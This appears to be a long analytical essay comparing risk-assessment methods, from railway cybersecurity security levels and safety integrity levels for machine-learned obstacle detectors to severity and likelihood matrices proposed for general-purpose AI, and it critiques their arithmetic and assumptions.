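In this combined approach, the type of attacker determines the initial SL. The team then assumes that the zone meets the requirements of that SL and places each threat scenario in an agreed risk matrix. Scenarios that endanger trains should fall in the green or yellow cells. If a scenario lands in orange or red, either the SL was too low or the scenario involves something other than safety, such as loss of reputation after a data breach. The team then adds requirements, keeping those unrelated to safety separate.

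Braband had described another version in 2016, which starts from SL 1 in all seven areas and works upwards. His example has three scenarios:

| Scenario | Likelihood | Impact | SL from the 2015 formula | Braband's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | unlikely | minor | 0 | Acceptable at SL 1 |
| Y | unlikely | major | 1 | Raise user identification and use control to 2 |
| Z | likely | moderate | 2 | Raise integrity to 2, then to 3 if necessary |

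The result is (2, 2, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1). The zone gets strong protection where a scenario has exposed a weakness, and the team has to think about what that weakness is. With the formula, the team would only have learned that Z needs "level 2". Each change can affect other scenarios, so the team has to reassess all the scenarios.

Braband expects both versions to agree on whether the risks are tolerable, but I doubt that they are equally safe. If the team underestimates a likelihood when working upwards from SL 1, the zone stays at SL 1. If it makes the same mistake after starting from the attacker, the zone keeps the level needed against that attacker. The matrix can then raise the protection but is not used to justify the lower level, where a guess about likelihood would do the most harm. This limit matters because Braband assumes an agreed matrix "without further justification".

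### Attack graphs

A team can check only the scenarios it has thought of. An *attack graph* helps with this by breaking an attacker's goal into steps, much as a fault tree breaks down a failure. In *Risk Assessment Graphs*, Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023) add countermeasures and consequences to such graphs so that one diagram covers the whole assessment. They rate each step by its "attack feasibility" and avoid the word "probability" because the value is not a probability in any statistical sense.

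They take their scales from the German pre-standard and extend them to run from 1 to 5. In their example, breaking into a computer centre takes basic resources and knowledge (1 each), which gives a feasibility of 5. The intruder has to be there in person, which lowers it to 4. Restricting access to the building raises the required resources and knowledge to 2 each, and the feasibility falls to 3.

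Although the scales look the same, the pre-standard uses them to grade the attacker whom the railway expects, while the graph uses them to grade what each step requires, an approach that Braband expressly advises against. The two methods can give opposite results. An attack that takes extraordinary resources and knowledge has a feasibility of 1, and the example matrix then rates the risk "low" even if the impact is severe. Under the pre-standard, an expected attacker with extended means leads to SL 4, or SL 3 after a reduction. Required effort is easier to check, because a tester can try the attack, but it does not show whether anyone with the necessary means is interested.

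The rule for combining steps also needs care. To guess a password in the example, an attacker has to obtain the password file (knowledge 3) and find a weak password in it (knowledge 2). Unger and colleagues add these values to get 5, "extraordinary" knowledge, and a feasibility of 2. But one person with medium knowledge could do both steps. Taking the higher knowledge value instead gives a feasibility of 4, which would raise this route's own risk of a data leak from "moderate" to "significant". The overall rating in the example stays the same because other routes already have a feasibility of 4. Their framework allows taking the higher value, which seems better for knowledge. Adding makes more sense for resources, since the attacker needs resources for both steps.

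In a project for the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, the team drew graphs for 21 possible uses of future railway technology, with more than 900 nodes in total. The number of graphs shows that the method is workable on a realistic scale. The team also found the graphs much clearer than tables, though this is their own impression from the project.

### From the German pre-standard to IEC 63452

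Outside Germany, railways mostly follow CLC/TS 50701, a European technical specification that adapts IEC 62443. Genorma's *CLC/TS 50701:2021*, a catalogue entry, shows that a 2023 edition has replaced the first one. Likelihood is back in this specification, in a form that says more about the system than about the attacker. As Unger and colleagues describe it, the analyst rates exposure (how easily an attacker can reach the system) and vulnerability (how easily an attacker can exploit its flaws) from 1 to 3:

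likelihood = exposure + vulnerability − 1

The result ranges from 1 to 5 and is plotted against four classes of impact in a matrix. A well-guarded system with obvious flaws (1 + 3 − 1) scores 3, as does an exposed system with almost none (3 + 1 − 1). Like the product in the 2015 draft, the sum is not a measurement, because nobody has shown that one step of exposure is equivalent to one step of vulnerability. But engineers can at least inspect a system's exposure and vulnerability, which they cannot do with an attacker's intentions.

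EUG, EULYNX and OCORA, three groups working on common European signalling designs, have built a method on this specification. Their *ERORAT Guideline* (2025) says the German pre-standard is not widely used because it is only a national pre-standard, but adopts what it calls a "very useful option", lowering the SL for railway-specific factors. A team using the method first determines the strongest type of attacker. It sets an initial SL for each threat according to the impact, lowers it where reducing factors apply, and selects the matching requirements. It assesses the risk only after these steps, and adds measures until it can accept the remaining risk.

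This method is close to Braband's combined approach, and it corrects two of the pre-standard's weaknesses by assessing individual threats and giving impact a larger role. But the groups provide its spreadsheet only to their members, so outsiders cannot fully check how it arrives at a rating.

In January 2026, security experts from Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, worked with manufacturers and railway operators to apply the method to a generic signalling architecture. EU-Rail's *Detailed Risk Assessment* (2026) rates the initial risk as "very high" for every zone and conduit it covers, and the risk after countermeasures as "medium", which is exactly the level it accepts. "Medium" is the second of four steps and has no rate attached, so it cannot be compared with the legal limit for technical failures. The rating adds little to the list of countermeasures, which is the useful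 result.

The planned successor to the European specification is IEC 63452, the first international standard for railway cybersecurity. Benoliel (2023), in a conference presentation, reports that all 23 voting members approved the project in May 2022. National committees voted on a full draft in autumn 2025, and the Serbian standards institute records that it was approved for registration as a final draft on 7 November 2025. DIN held a public consultation on the German version in the summer of 2026. The European edition is still unpublished, and the standards seller iTeh gives 15 February 2027 as its publication date.

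The table of contents of the 2025 draft lists a code of practice, a reference system and explicit risk evaluation, the same three routes that EU law offers for safety. The draft keeps security and safety separate, much as Braband wanted. According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft sets no safety requirements and only gives guidance on how the two are related.

A railway that uses a code of practice or a reference system may not need to estimate the likelihood of an attack itself. EU-Rail intends its assessment for this purpose and expects a wide range of projects to reuse it. This saves work and avoids inconsistent guesses, but many railways will then rely on the same judgement. If somebody finds a flaw in a countermeasure they all use, "medium" may be wrong for all of them at once.

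## Safety requirements for functions performed by machine learning

A railway might replace the contact in the switch detector with a camera and a neural network, a program that has learned from example images to tell a straight switch from a diverging one. The consequences of a wrong report would stay the same, and so would the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. More generally, Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that engineers can assign a SIL to an AI system by the same methods they use for any other control system, because the hazard analysis treats it as a black box. The SIL depends on the consequences of a failure and on whatever else could prevent the accident.

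### Nursing robots, driving systems and assistants

The rule works for any function whose dangerous failures someone can list in advance. Braband and Schäbe say that a nursing robot would surely need a SIL, because it gives medicine and carries patients. Nursing is too broad for a single requirement, so each requirement would have to cover a narrower function, such as giving the prescribed dose. An overdose could kill one patient, which is class D on the railway scale, though a hospital would need its own limit. The black-box argument shows that the robot needs a requirement, but not how strict it should be.

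Driving systems also need a safety integrity level (SIL), since they can cause accidents, but it is hard to divide driving into functions. Foreste and colleagues left perception to another team and warned that detecting a danger and reacting to it are hard to separate in a safety analysis. They could not confirm the designers' assumption that the driving module needed only "basic integrity", the lowest and cheapest grade. They were able to raise this doubt by treating the software as a black box, without looking inside it.

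Braband and Schäbe are too lenient in saying that assistance systems normally need no SIL if a human can always override them. The rule holds in class D, where the full six points for human action relax the limit to 10⁻⁵ per hour and no SIL applies, but in class E the same six points still leave SIL 1. The human also has to notice the system's mistake, and a driver who has come to trust the assistant may not be looking for mistakes.

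### A budget for statistical errors

Setting a limit for the switch camera is much easier than proving that the network meets it. For ordinary software, engineers follow the development rules for the SIL and then treat the remaining mistakes as negligible. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, explain why these rules fit a network badly. Its behaviour comes from many numbers set during training, so nobody can trace a requirement to specific lines of code. Testers normally check how much of the code their tests have run, but a single random image can run most of a network's code, so this check shows almost nothing about whether the network meets its requirements.

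Braband and Schäbe propose to treat the model's errors like random hardware failures and to give them part of the permitted failure rate. Their example is a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured value, which follows a bell curve in each group. A SIL 1 function that works only on demand may fail in up to 10% of cases. They allow 5% for the hardware and 5% for the model:

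0.05 = α + 2γ = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125

Here α is the probability that the program puts an object in the wrong group. The program estimates the mean and spread of each curve from samples, so the analyst calculates α using pessimistic values for both. γ is the probability that the true value is even worse than the pessimistic one, and it counts twice, once for the mean and once for the spread.

For SIL 4, the total budget is 0.0001. Dividing it in the same proportions leaves 0.000025 for α, so the boundary between the groups must lie about 4.1 standard deviations from the mean instead of 2.0. The change looks modest only because the calculation assumes that the bell curve continues that far out. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it takes the true distribution as known. They pose a slightly harder problem as a research challenge, with two sets of points in a plane and an unknown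 model. They write that if nobody can make a safety argument for this problem, at least some kinds of AI are unusable for safety functions.

A trained network normally gives the same answer to the same image, so its errors are random only in that the images it receives vary. If it fails to detect people in dark coats at dusk, every train with that network will fail to detect them every evening. An error rate from a test therefore applies in service only if each kind of image is as common in the test as it is in service.

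Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that this is implausible for most image collections. The people who build these collections choose categories and fill them with whatever pictures they can find, but the usual margins of error hold only for random samples. They point to image classifiers that did much worse on new test sets assembled in the same way as the originals. They make an exception for cases such as all the X-rays from one hospital in a year. A railway could similarly record everything its cameras see for a year, but very few of the images would show a person on the track. According to Europe's Rail's *Release of the Open Data Set* (2026), the industry still lacks open, standardised data that adequately cover rare, safety-critical events.

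### Hours without a failure

A railway could also ignore the model and measure how long it runs without a dangerous failure. Braband and Schäbe give 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. The factor of 3 matches a standard statistical rule that if nothing fails in 3 ÷ *r* hours, the failure rate is below *r* per hour with 95% confidence. By this rule, their SIL 1 figure is enough to demonstrate the lowest failure rate in the SIL 1 band, but their SIL 4 figure is enough only for the highest rate in the SIL 4 band. Demonstrating the limit for the switch would take ten times as long as their SIL 4 figure.

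| Rate demonstrated | Failure-free hours | Time for 1,000 trains at 12 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ per hour (SIL 1) | 3 × 10⁶ | 8 months |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour (upper limit of SIL 4) | 3 × 10⁸ | 68 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour (the switch) | 3 × 10⁹ | 685 years |

Strictly speaking, the count of hours restarts whenever engineers retrain the network. Braband and Schäbe conclude that enough hours are hard to accumulate and that an assessor has to analyse the model itself.

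They see two ways to avoid that analysis. The railway can give AI only tasks in which a failure hurts nobody, or it can add a simple conventional device, with the required SIL, that checks every dangerous decision and blocks it if necessary. Automatic train protection is such a device for speed. The old contact could check the switch camera, though the railway would then hardly need the camera. No equally simple check is available for a person or a fallen tree on the track.

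### Six detectors for one obstacle

Obstacle detection is therefore the hardest test of the method. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) quantifies the risk for freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h with nobody on board. It sets a target of less than 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, which is SIL 3, on the grounds that fewer people are in danger when a freight train hits something.

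They judged that a single learned detector could not meet this target. The published error probabilities for recognising images, as they stood then, were no lower than 0.02. Gleirscher and colleagues assumed 0.04 for each detector and two events a day in which an obstacle appears or the camera image is degraded. The table follows their formula:

| Arrangement | Probability of a miss | Misses per hour |
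|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module with two independent detectors | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two independent modules | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three independent modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A second detector makes missed detections 25 times rarer, but the module still exceeds the target rate by a factor of more than 1,000. The paper mistakenly gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module, but its inputs yield 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Two modules fall just short of the target, and three meet it with a large margin.

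This design increases false alarms. A module reports an obstacle if any one of its detectors does, and the train brakes as soon as the three modules disagree. If each of the six detectors raised a false alarm once in 100 hours, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals for such systems.

### Can learned detectors be independent?

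The result of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ comes from multiplying six probabilities, which is correct only if the detectors fail independently. Suppose all six detectors share one in a hundred of their misses, for example because an object was absent from all their training images. Shared misses alone then occur at 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, over 300 times the target. To meet the target, no more than about one in 33,000 of a detector's misses can be common to all six.

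To make the two detectors in a module independent, Gleirscher and colleagues give them separate cameras, processors and power supplies. Preferably, one detector should use conventional image processing without AI; otherwise, both should be neural networks, trained differently. For every test image, the researchers would then identify the pixels that were essential to each detector's answer and use a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related. If they are, the network needs different training data or a different structure.

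This test does not measure whether the detectors miss the same people. Two detectors can rely on different pixels and still both overlook a person in dark clothing. Two good detectors should rely on the same part of the image when there is a person in it, so they might fail the test because they work correctly. Finding no relationship is also weak evidence that none exists, especially for an event as rare as a shared miss.

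Counting shared misses directly would be more convincing, but the railway would need about 2.5 million representative images of obstacles, without one shared miss, to show that all six detectors fail together less often than the target allows. Testing the whole system as a black box would take just as many images. Redundancy makes the system better, but it reduces testing only if the engineers have another good reason to believe the detectors fail independently.

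EN 50129, the railway standard for safety-related electronics, accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults, as Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which takes into account faults left by imperfect training. But Braband and Schäbe note that the 2019 draft of that standard specifies what to argue but not how.

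The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator for safety at work, has funded a version of barrier analysis for AI. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, applies it to a small self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory. (The work does not necessarily reflect HSE policy.) In one scenario, the vehicle's navigation gradually gets worse as the factory changes, and would cause a collision once in ten years. Four layers of protection stand in the way:

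| Layer | Fails | Chambers's note on independence |
|---|---|---|
| AI that detects anomalies and stops the vehicle | 1 time in 10 | May fail with the main AI if both learned from similar data |
| Remote operator | 1 time in 10 | Fatigue and slow response |
| Separate collision avoidance with lidar (laser ranging) | 1 time in 100 | Different sensor and algorithm |
| Emergency stop button | 1 time in 10 | Independent of the AI software |

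Multiplying all the factors gives one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000. But the anomaly detector gets full credit despite the note beside it. Without that credit, the result exactly meets the target. The stop button and the remote override both need an operator, and if the same person is responsible for both, one lapse defeats both layers. The result is then one collision in 10,000 years, ten times worse than the target. Deductions for dependence, like those in the railway's table for barriers, would have revealed this problem.

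Chambers is right to conclude in general that analysts cannot assume layers are independent, because AI failures can spread across software boundaries. The accompanying fault tree represents this better than the worksheet because it shows "insufficient or biased training data" in two places as the same basic event, so an analyst can see that one bad dataset would affect both branches.

### From 10⁻⁷ per hour to 1% per obstacle

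In more recent work, a German research project on driverless regional trains has relaxed the target and now aims to miss no more than 1% of obstacles (Zeller, 2025, *safe.trAIn*). Its principle is "overall as good as driver", so it uses the legal route of comparison with a reference system.

A 1% limit on missed obstacles makes the engineering far easier. Two independent detectors that each miss 4% of obstacles, like those in the freight study, would be enough. Two would still be enough if they shared about a fifth of their misses, compared with one in 33,000 under the earlier requirement. Detecting about 300 obstacles without a miss would demonstrate a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, if the obstacles were a random sample of real ones.

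The two targets are equivalent only if a train meets a dangerous obstacle about once in 100,000 hours. At the freight study's rate of two events a day, a 1% miss rate would mean 8 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour, more than 8,000 times the older limit. Zeller's justification is that regional trains rarely encounter obstacles. This is plausible, since the two daily events also included degraded images, but Zeller gives no frequency. A railway would have to establish the frequency for its own lines, and a line through a town with many trespassers might need a stricter target.

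It is also unclear how well human drivers perform. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) confirms that EU law allows the comparison with a driver if the functions and interfaces are similar, but finds few published measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles. Thomas and Conrad contrast a simple assumption of one human error in 1,000 hours with a 2024 study in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. The 30% figure depends on both seeing the obstacle and stopping in time, and a train with a perfect detector and the same brakes would still hit some obstacles. The figure therefore does not justify a detector that misses 70% of obstacles.

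It is still difficult to show that a detector meets even the 1% target. The project's safety argument relies on suitable development processes, redundancy, an understanding of why the system makes its decisions, tests, and monitoring in service. Strength in one area is supposed to compensate for weakness in another, but Zeller gives no rule for how much. The design includes a laser-based detector without AI alongside the learned ones, which is a better basis for independence than two networks trained differently.

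*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports which of 22 known weaknesses of AI the project could deal with. Existing methods were adequate for many of them, including inaccurate labels and networks that fit their training data too closely. The project could not show that it had controlled four others: differences between simulated and real images, unreliability in unusual situations, uncertainty in the model's answers, and gradual change in the data once the system is in service. This is a serious shortcoming because the project tests partly in simulation and calculates its miss rate from prepared data, so the 1% figure could be wrong for the railway even if it is correct for the test scenarios.

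Standards do not yet settle how to show that machine-learned functions are safe. *ATO application scenarios*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), accepts that nobody can prove the safety of such systems by fully analysing how they work, and turns to scenario-based testing, as the car industry does. But the car industry has not solved the problem either. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that *ISO 8800*, the industry's specification for AI safety, does not vary its methods with the required integrity level. A stricter level therefore does not lead to stricter work on the learned part, although it does for ordinary software. *Safe.trAIn* (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025), the final report by the German standards body DIN on its part of the project, says there are still no concrete standards for AI-based perception, though the project wrote two of its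 own.

Trials have begun with slow, empty trains. In *Results of automatically stabling* (Europe's Rail, 2026), a driverless train parked itself and applied its full service brake whenever the perception system had a fault. In static tests in a shunting yard, in daylight and good visibility, the system detected people at about 50 to 70 metres. A train that brakes at 0.8 m/s² needs about 50 metres to stop from 32 km/h and about 700 metres from 120 km/h, not counting reaction time. At the speed in the freight study, this system would detect a person far too late for the train to stop, no matter how rarely it missed anyone. In a related German project, AutomatedTrain, a person in the control centre decides what happens after the train has stopped for an obstacle. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Germany's rail digitalisation programme, says that human assessment is currently more reliable and gets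 trains moving again sooner.

According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, railways as of 2026 still use AI only for functions that are not critical to safety. They add that AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80 to 99%, which falls short of what the tolerable hazard rates require. Comparing the two also requires knowing how often the system makes a decision, because accuracy is measured per decision and a hazard rate per hour. A detector that is right 99% of the time could meet a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour if a train needed it once in 100,000 hours. A switch camera with the same accuracy, on a line with one train an hour, would give a wrong report about every four days.

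## Matrices for the harms of general-purpose AI

The railway method starts with a list of functions. A switch camera has one task, so engineers can list the ways it might fail dangerously. Nobody has a list of functions for a general-purpose AI model, which writes software, drafts letters and answers medical questions, because its developer does not know in advance what people will ask it to do. A matrix of its harms therefore has to start from something else.

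### A number and a letter for each hazard

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adapts a matrix from an American military standard, MIL-STD-882E. Each hazard gets a severity number and a frequency letter: A (frequent), B (probable), C (occasional), D (remote) or E (improbable). The resulting *hazard risk index* runs from 1A, the worst, to 4E.

| Category | Harm |
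|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, major loss of assets or irreversible environmental damage |
| 2, critical | Incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm; serious errors affecting many people |
| 3, major | Injury or serious errors affecting a few people |
| 4, minor | Injury or errors without long-term harm |

The index pairs a number with a letter, as in 2B, so the two can't be multiplied. This avoids the worst fault of scores made from class numbers. The categories are harder to use. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer detection program trained on data that underrepresents some groups misses cancers on non-white skin. Khlaaf rates this 2B, but a missed skin cancer can kill, which would make it category 1. The categories overlap because category 1 describes outcomes, while category 2 partly describes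 kinds of wrongdoing, such as discrimination, that can lead to death.

A bigger gap is that the probabilities behind the frequency letters have no unit. Khlaaf rates biased text from a language model as "occasional", with a probability between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. If that is the probability per answer, a model that gives a billion answers a day produces between one million and 100 million biased ones. If it is the probability per year, the model produces one biased answer every 10 to 1,000 years. Khlaaf leaves the estimation of likelihood to future research, because a model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. The index also has no external limit to separate tolerable cells from intolerable ones.

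Khlaaf's better idea is to use an *operational design domain* in place of the missing list of functions. Makers of self-driving cars use this term for the conditions under which a car is supposed to work, such as motorways in clear weather. For an AI model, the assessor would specify the application, the users, the part of the system where the harm arises, the groups legally protected against discrimination, and the assets at stake. A model with many uses would then need a separate assessment for each. Khlaaf points to aviation, where authorities certify a particular design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

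Assessing a general-purpose model in one application is much closer to assessing a railway system. Finding skin cancer in a hospital, for example, is a specific function, and the hospital can train its doctors and check whether they catch the model's mistakes. This approach helps less when a company sells access to the public, because the users choose the application.

### Six levels, from one death to 500 million

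Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, borrow a method from nuclear power, where engineers estimate the probability of each chain of events that could damage a reactor core. Instead of functions, an assessor using their version works through a catalogue of the model's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect.

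For each entry, the assessor looks for two kinds of hazard: the model may fail at a useful task, for example by giving a wrong dose, or it may succeed at a harmful one, for example by helping a criminal break into a power station's computers. The railway matrix does not cover the second kind, because a tolerable hazard rate limits how often equipment fails, and a model that gives a criminal excellent help has not failed in that sense.

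The assessor then splits each scenario into steps and multiplies their probabilities:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it) × P(harm follows from the misuse)

Test results can help estimate how likely individual steps are. For instance, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, that is partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to get past it.

Severity has six levels, and they get wider as they go up:

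| Level | Deaths, from | Top of the class ÷ bottom | One of the paper's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 | 20 | 35 | A plane crash |
| 3 | 700 | 57 | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 88 | The Iraq War |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 143 | A pandemic worse than Covid-19 |
| 6 | 500 million | open | A third world war |

The limits are rounded products of Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The first limit is 21, the next is 21 × 34 = 714, the next is 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this growth because the effects of AI can cascade from a local incident to a global one. That is a reason to cover a huge range, but it hardly explains why the classes should be widest where mistakes are most serious.

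Likelihood comes in tenfold bands and refers to a whole assessment period, such as one or five years. A table then converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. Nobody multiplies ranks here, but the wide classes still put some scenarios in the wrong order, as these hypothetical ones show:

| Scenario | Chance in the period | Expected deaths | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 deaths | 1 in 90 | 8 | 6 |
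| 400 million deaths | 1 in 110,000 | 3,600 | 5 |

The scenario with the lower rating has more than 400 times the expected deaths of the scenario with the higher rating. This happens because expected deaths can vary by a factor of about 1,400 within a cell in the level 5 column, compared with about 32 within a class D cell in the railway matrix. Aversion to disasters cannot explain the difference in ratings, since the larger disaster gets the lower rating.

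The likelihood scale also has a gap between its two lowest bands. The second-lowest band ends at one in 100 million and the lowest begins at one in a trillion, so a chance of one in a billion falls in neither.

The final report card shows the highest risk level in each group so that milder scenarios don't lower the rating. Fifty scenarios at level 5 therefore produce the same result as one. The railway matrix has a similar limitation because it sets limits for each function separately. Unlike the railway matrix, the table from 0 to 9 doesn't set a level above which a risk is unacceptable, so readers of the report card have to choose one. The spreadsheet for these assessments was still in its first user tests when the paper appeared.

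### What 272 experts expect by 2030

A Delphi study asks experts the same questions over several rounds. After each round, they see the others' anonymous answers and reasons, and may change their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks. Each expert rated only those in their own field, and between 34 and 163 experts claimed the relevant knowledge for each risk.

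For every risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five classes of harm during the next five years. The scale defines each class for ten kinds of harm. Three of them look like this, slightly shortened:

| Class | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Minor injuries at most | Below $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2, minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
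| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5, catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The experts estimated each risk's chance of catastrophe under two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and companies carry on as before. Here the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. In the other scenario, governments and companies take practical, cost-effective measures. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%, and only five risks stayed above 10%, but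 none of the 24 fell below 5%.

Spreading points over the classes is better than ticking one cell because it records a small chance of something much worse, which is also the purpose of the nested classes for weather warnings. Some of that advantage is lost when Saeri and colleagues average the class numbers into a "mean severity". An expert who is certain of class 4 gets a mean of 4, but so does one who splits the points equally between classes 3 and 5 and therefore sees an even chance of catastrophe. The probabilities of catastrophe are the figures to use because they show this difference.

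A loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, as does a million deaths, so a 21.5% chance of catastrophe is not the chance of a million deaths alone. After a pilot test, the team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already did more damage than that every year. If an expert added up the damage over five years, such a risk would only have to double to reach $100 billion. The team admits that experts may have pictured quite different ways for a risk to reach the top class.

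Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths, so the two sets of numbers do not contradict each other. But Saeri and colleagues concede that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than people with a record of accurate forecasts do, and that worried experts may be more willing to answer such a survey.

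### A score from 1 to 64

NVIDIA, the chip maker, also publishes AI models, and it scores their hazards by multiplication. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, give this formula in the version that applies from August 2025:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency is scored from 1 to 4, and each of the other four items is scored 0.5, 1 or 2. Each bracket therefore ranges from 1 to 4, and the overall score from 1 to 64. The first bracket is called "severity" and the second "observability", which is high for hazards that are hard to notice or foresee. Like the closely related risk priority number, the score has the faults that come from multiplying class numbers.

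A more surprising fault is that "severity" measures how long a hazard lasts and how quickly it begins, but not how many people it hurts. An electric shock that kills one person is instantaneous and permanent, so its severity is 4. A pandemic that kills millions over a year is permanent but gradual, so its severity is 2.5. If everything else is equal, the shock gets the higher score.

The paper's sample entry gives disinformation a score of 49, which falls to 5 after NVIDIA blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of use and adds hidden watermarks. The formula cannot produce 49, because the possible scores jump from 48 to 64. The entry is only a template, so this may not matter much, but the error suggests that nobody calculated the score. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact size of a single risk offers little insight and that comparing risks across models is far more valuable, but products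 of ranks are a poor basis for comparison.

NVIDIA's preliminary sorting is much sounder. It rates a model from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The highest of the three levels decides how closely the company examines the model, and no arithmetic is involved. A model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities is at level 5 and needs approval from an independent committee. The level can drop to 4 if NVIDIA tests the model under defined conditions and uses technical measures to confine it to them, as in Khlaaf's operational design domain. According to the paper, NVIDIA had no frontier model (one more capable than any in existence) under development at the time.

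Set beside the railway matrix, the four methods look like this:

| Method | Frequency refers to | How the axes combine | Where the line comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| German railway matrix | One function, per hour | Table | EU limit |
| Khlaaf | Not specified | Number beside letter | Assessors |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | One system, per assessment period | Table | Whoever uses the result |
| Saeri and colleagues | The world, over five years | Probability for each class of harm | 10%, for comparison only |
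| Simkin and colleagues | Words such as "low probability" | Multiplication | The company's principles |

### Deaths, bias and surveillance on one scale

Railway risk matrices can measure severity in fatalities and weighted injuries because nearly all the harm they cover is physical. A general-purpose model can also discriminate against job applicants, leak medical records or help a government spy on its citizens. A matrix that puts such harms in the same severity class treats them as equally bad, even if nobody has considered whether they are.

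Money shows how arbitrary this can get. The table divides the lowest financial loss in a class by the lowest number of deaths in the same class:

| Scale | Loss equivalent to one death |
|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues, levels 1 to 3 and 5 | $10 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, class 4 | about $1 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, class 5 | $100,000 |

In the Delphi study, the top severity class equates a death with a tenth as much money as the class below does, and a hundredth as much as Wisakanto's team does. The matrix for the crewless barge used about eight million dollars per death. Two groups that both report a "catastrophic" risk may therefore differ a hundredfold in how much money they equate with a life.

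Two entries in Wisakanto's table don't fit the pattern. Level 4 starts at $40 billion, but at $10 million per death it would start at $400 billion. Level 5, "extreme", starts at 15,000 people out of work for a year, which redundancies at one large company could reach, although level 4 starts at 12 million. Both figures are presumably misprints.

Harms without a price are even harder to rate. Wisakanto's team lists both Brexit and the Iraq War as examples of level 4. Saeri and colleagues suspect that permanent authoritarian rule may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, where their top class begins. They also asked about harm to AI systems, for which their scale had no column. The experts found this harm so hard to translate to the scale that the team left the results out of its main figures.

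Each kind of harm could have its own limit, as each railway function does, which would avoid the need for a common unit. A developer would have to meet one limit for leaks of private data and another for deaths. But separate limits don't help anyone deciding whether to spend a single budget on privacy or on biosecurity.

### How open is the top class?

Khlaaf's top category begins with a single death, so one fatal overdose and a worldwide pandemic are both rated 1. The railway's class E has the same problem, but it is much worse for a general-purpose model because the number of casualties isn't limited as it is on a train.

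Starting the top class higher narrows the range of death tolls it covers. The Delphi study starts it at one million deaths, and the world has about eight billion people, so the largest possible toll in the class is about 8,000 times the smallest. Wisakanto's top level starts at 500 million, which reduces the factor to 16, far narrower than the level below it. The top class therefore has an upper limit when harm is counted in deaths, and the large ranking errors come from the middle classes. Some people think extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent all future generations. For them, it makes no sense to put extinction and 500 million deaths in the same class.

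### Likelihoods without a record

For AI harms that leave a record, a frequency axis can work much as it does on the railway. For example, a company can count how often its model wrongly rejects applicants from one group, and Saeri and colleagues mention cybercrime as a field where estimates can be based partly on past events.

No such record exists for an AI catastrophe, and the fact that none has happened so far is only weak evidence that the rate is low. General-purpose chatbots have been in mass use for about four years. By the same rule that gives three million failure-free hours for SIL 1, four years without a catastrophe show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.75 catastrophes a year. This estimate also assumes that next year's models will behave like earlier ones.

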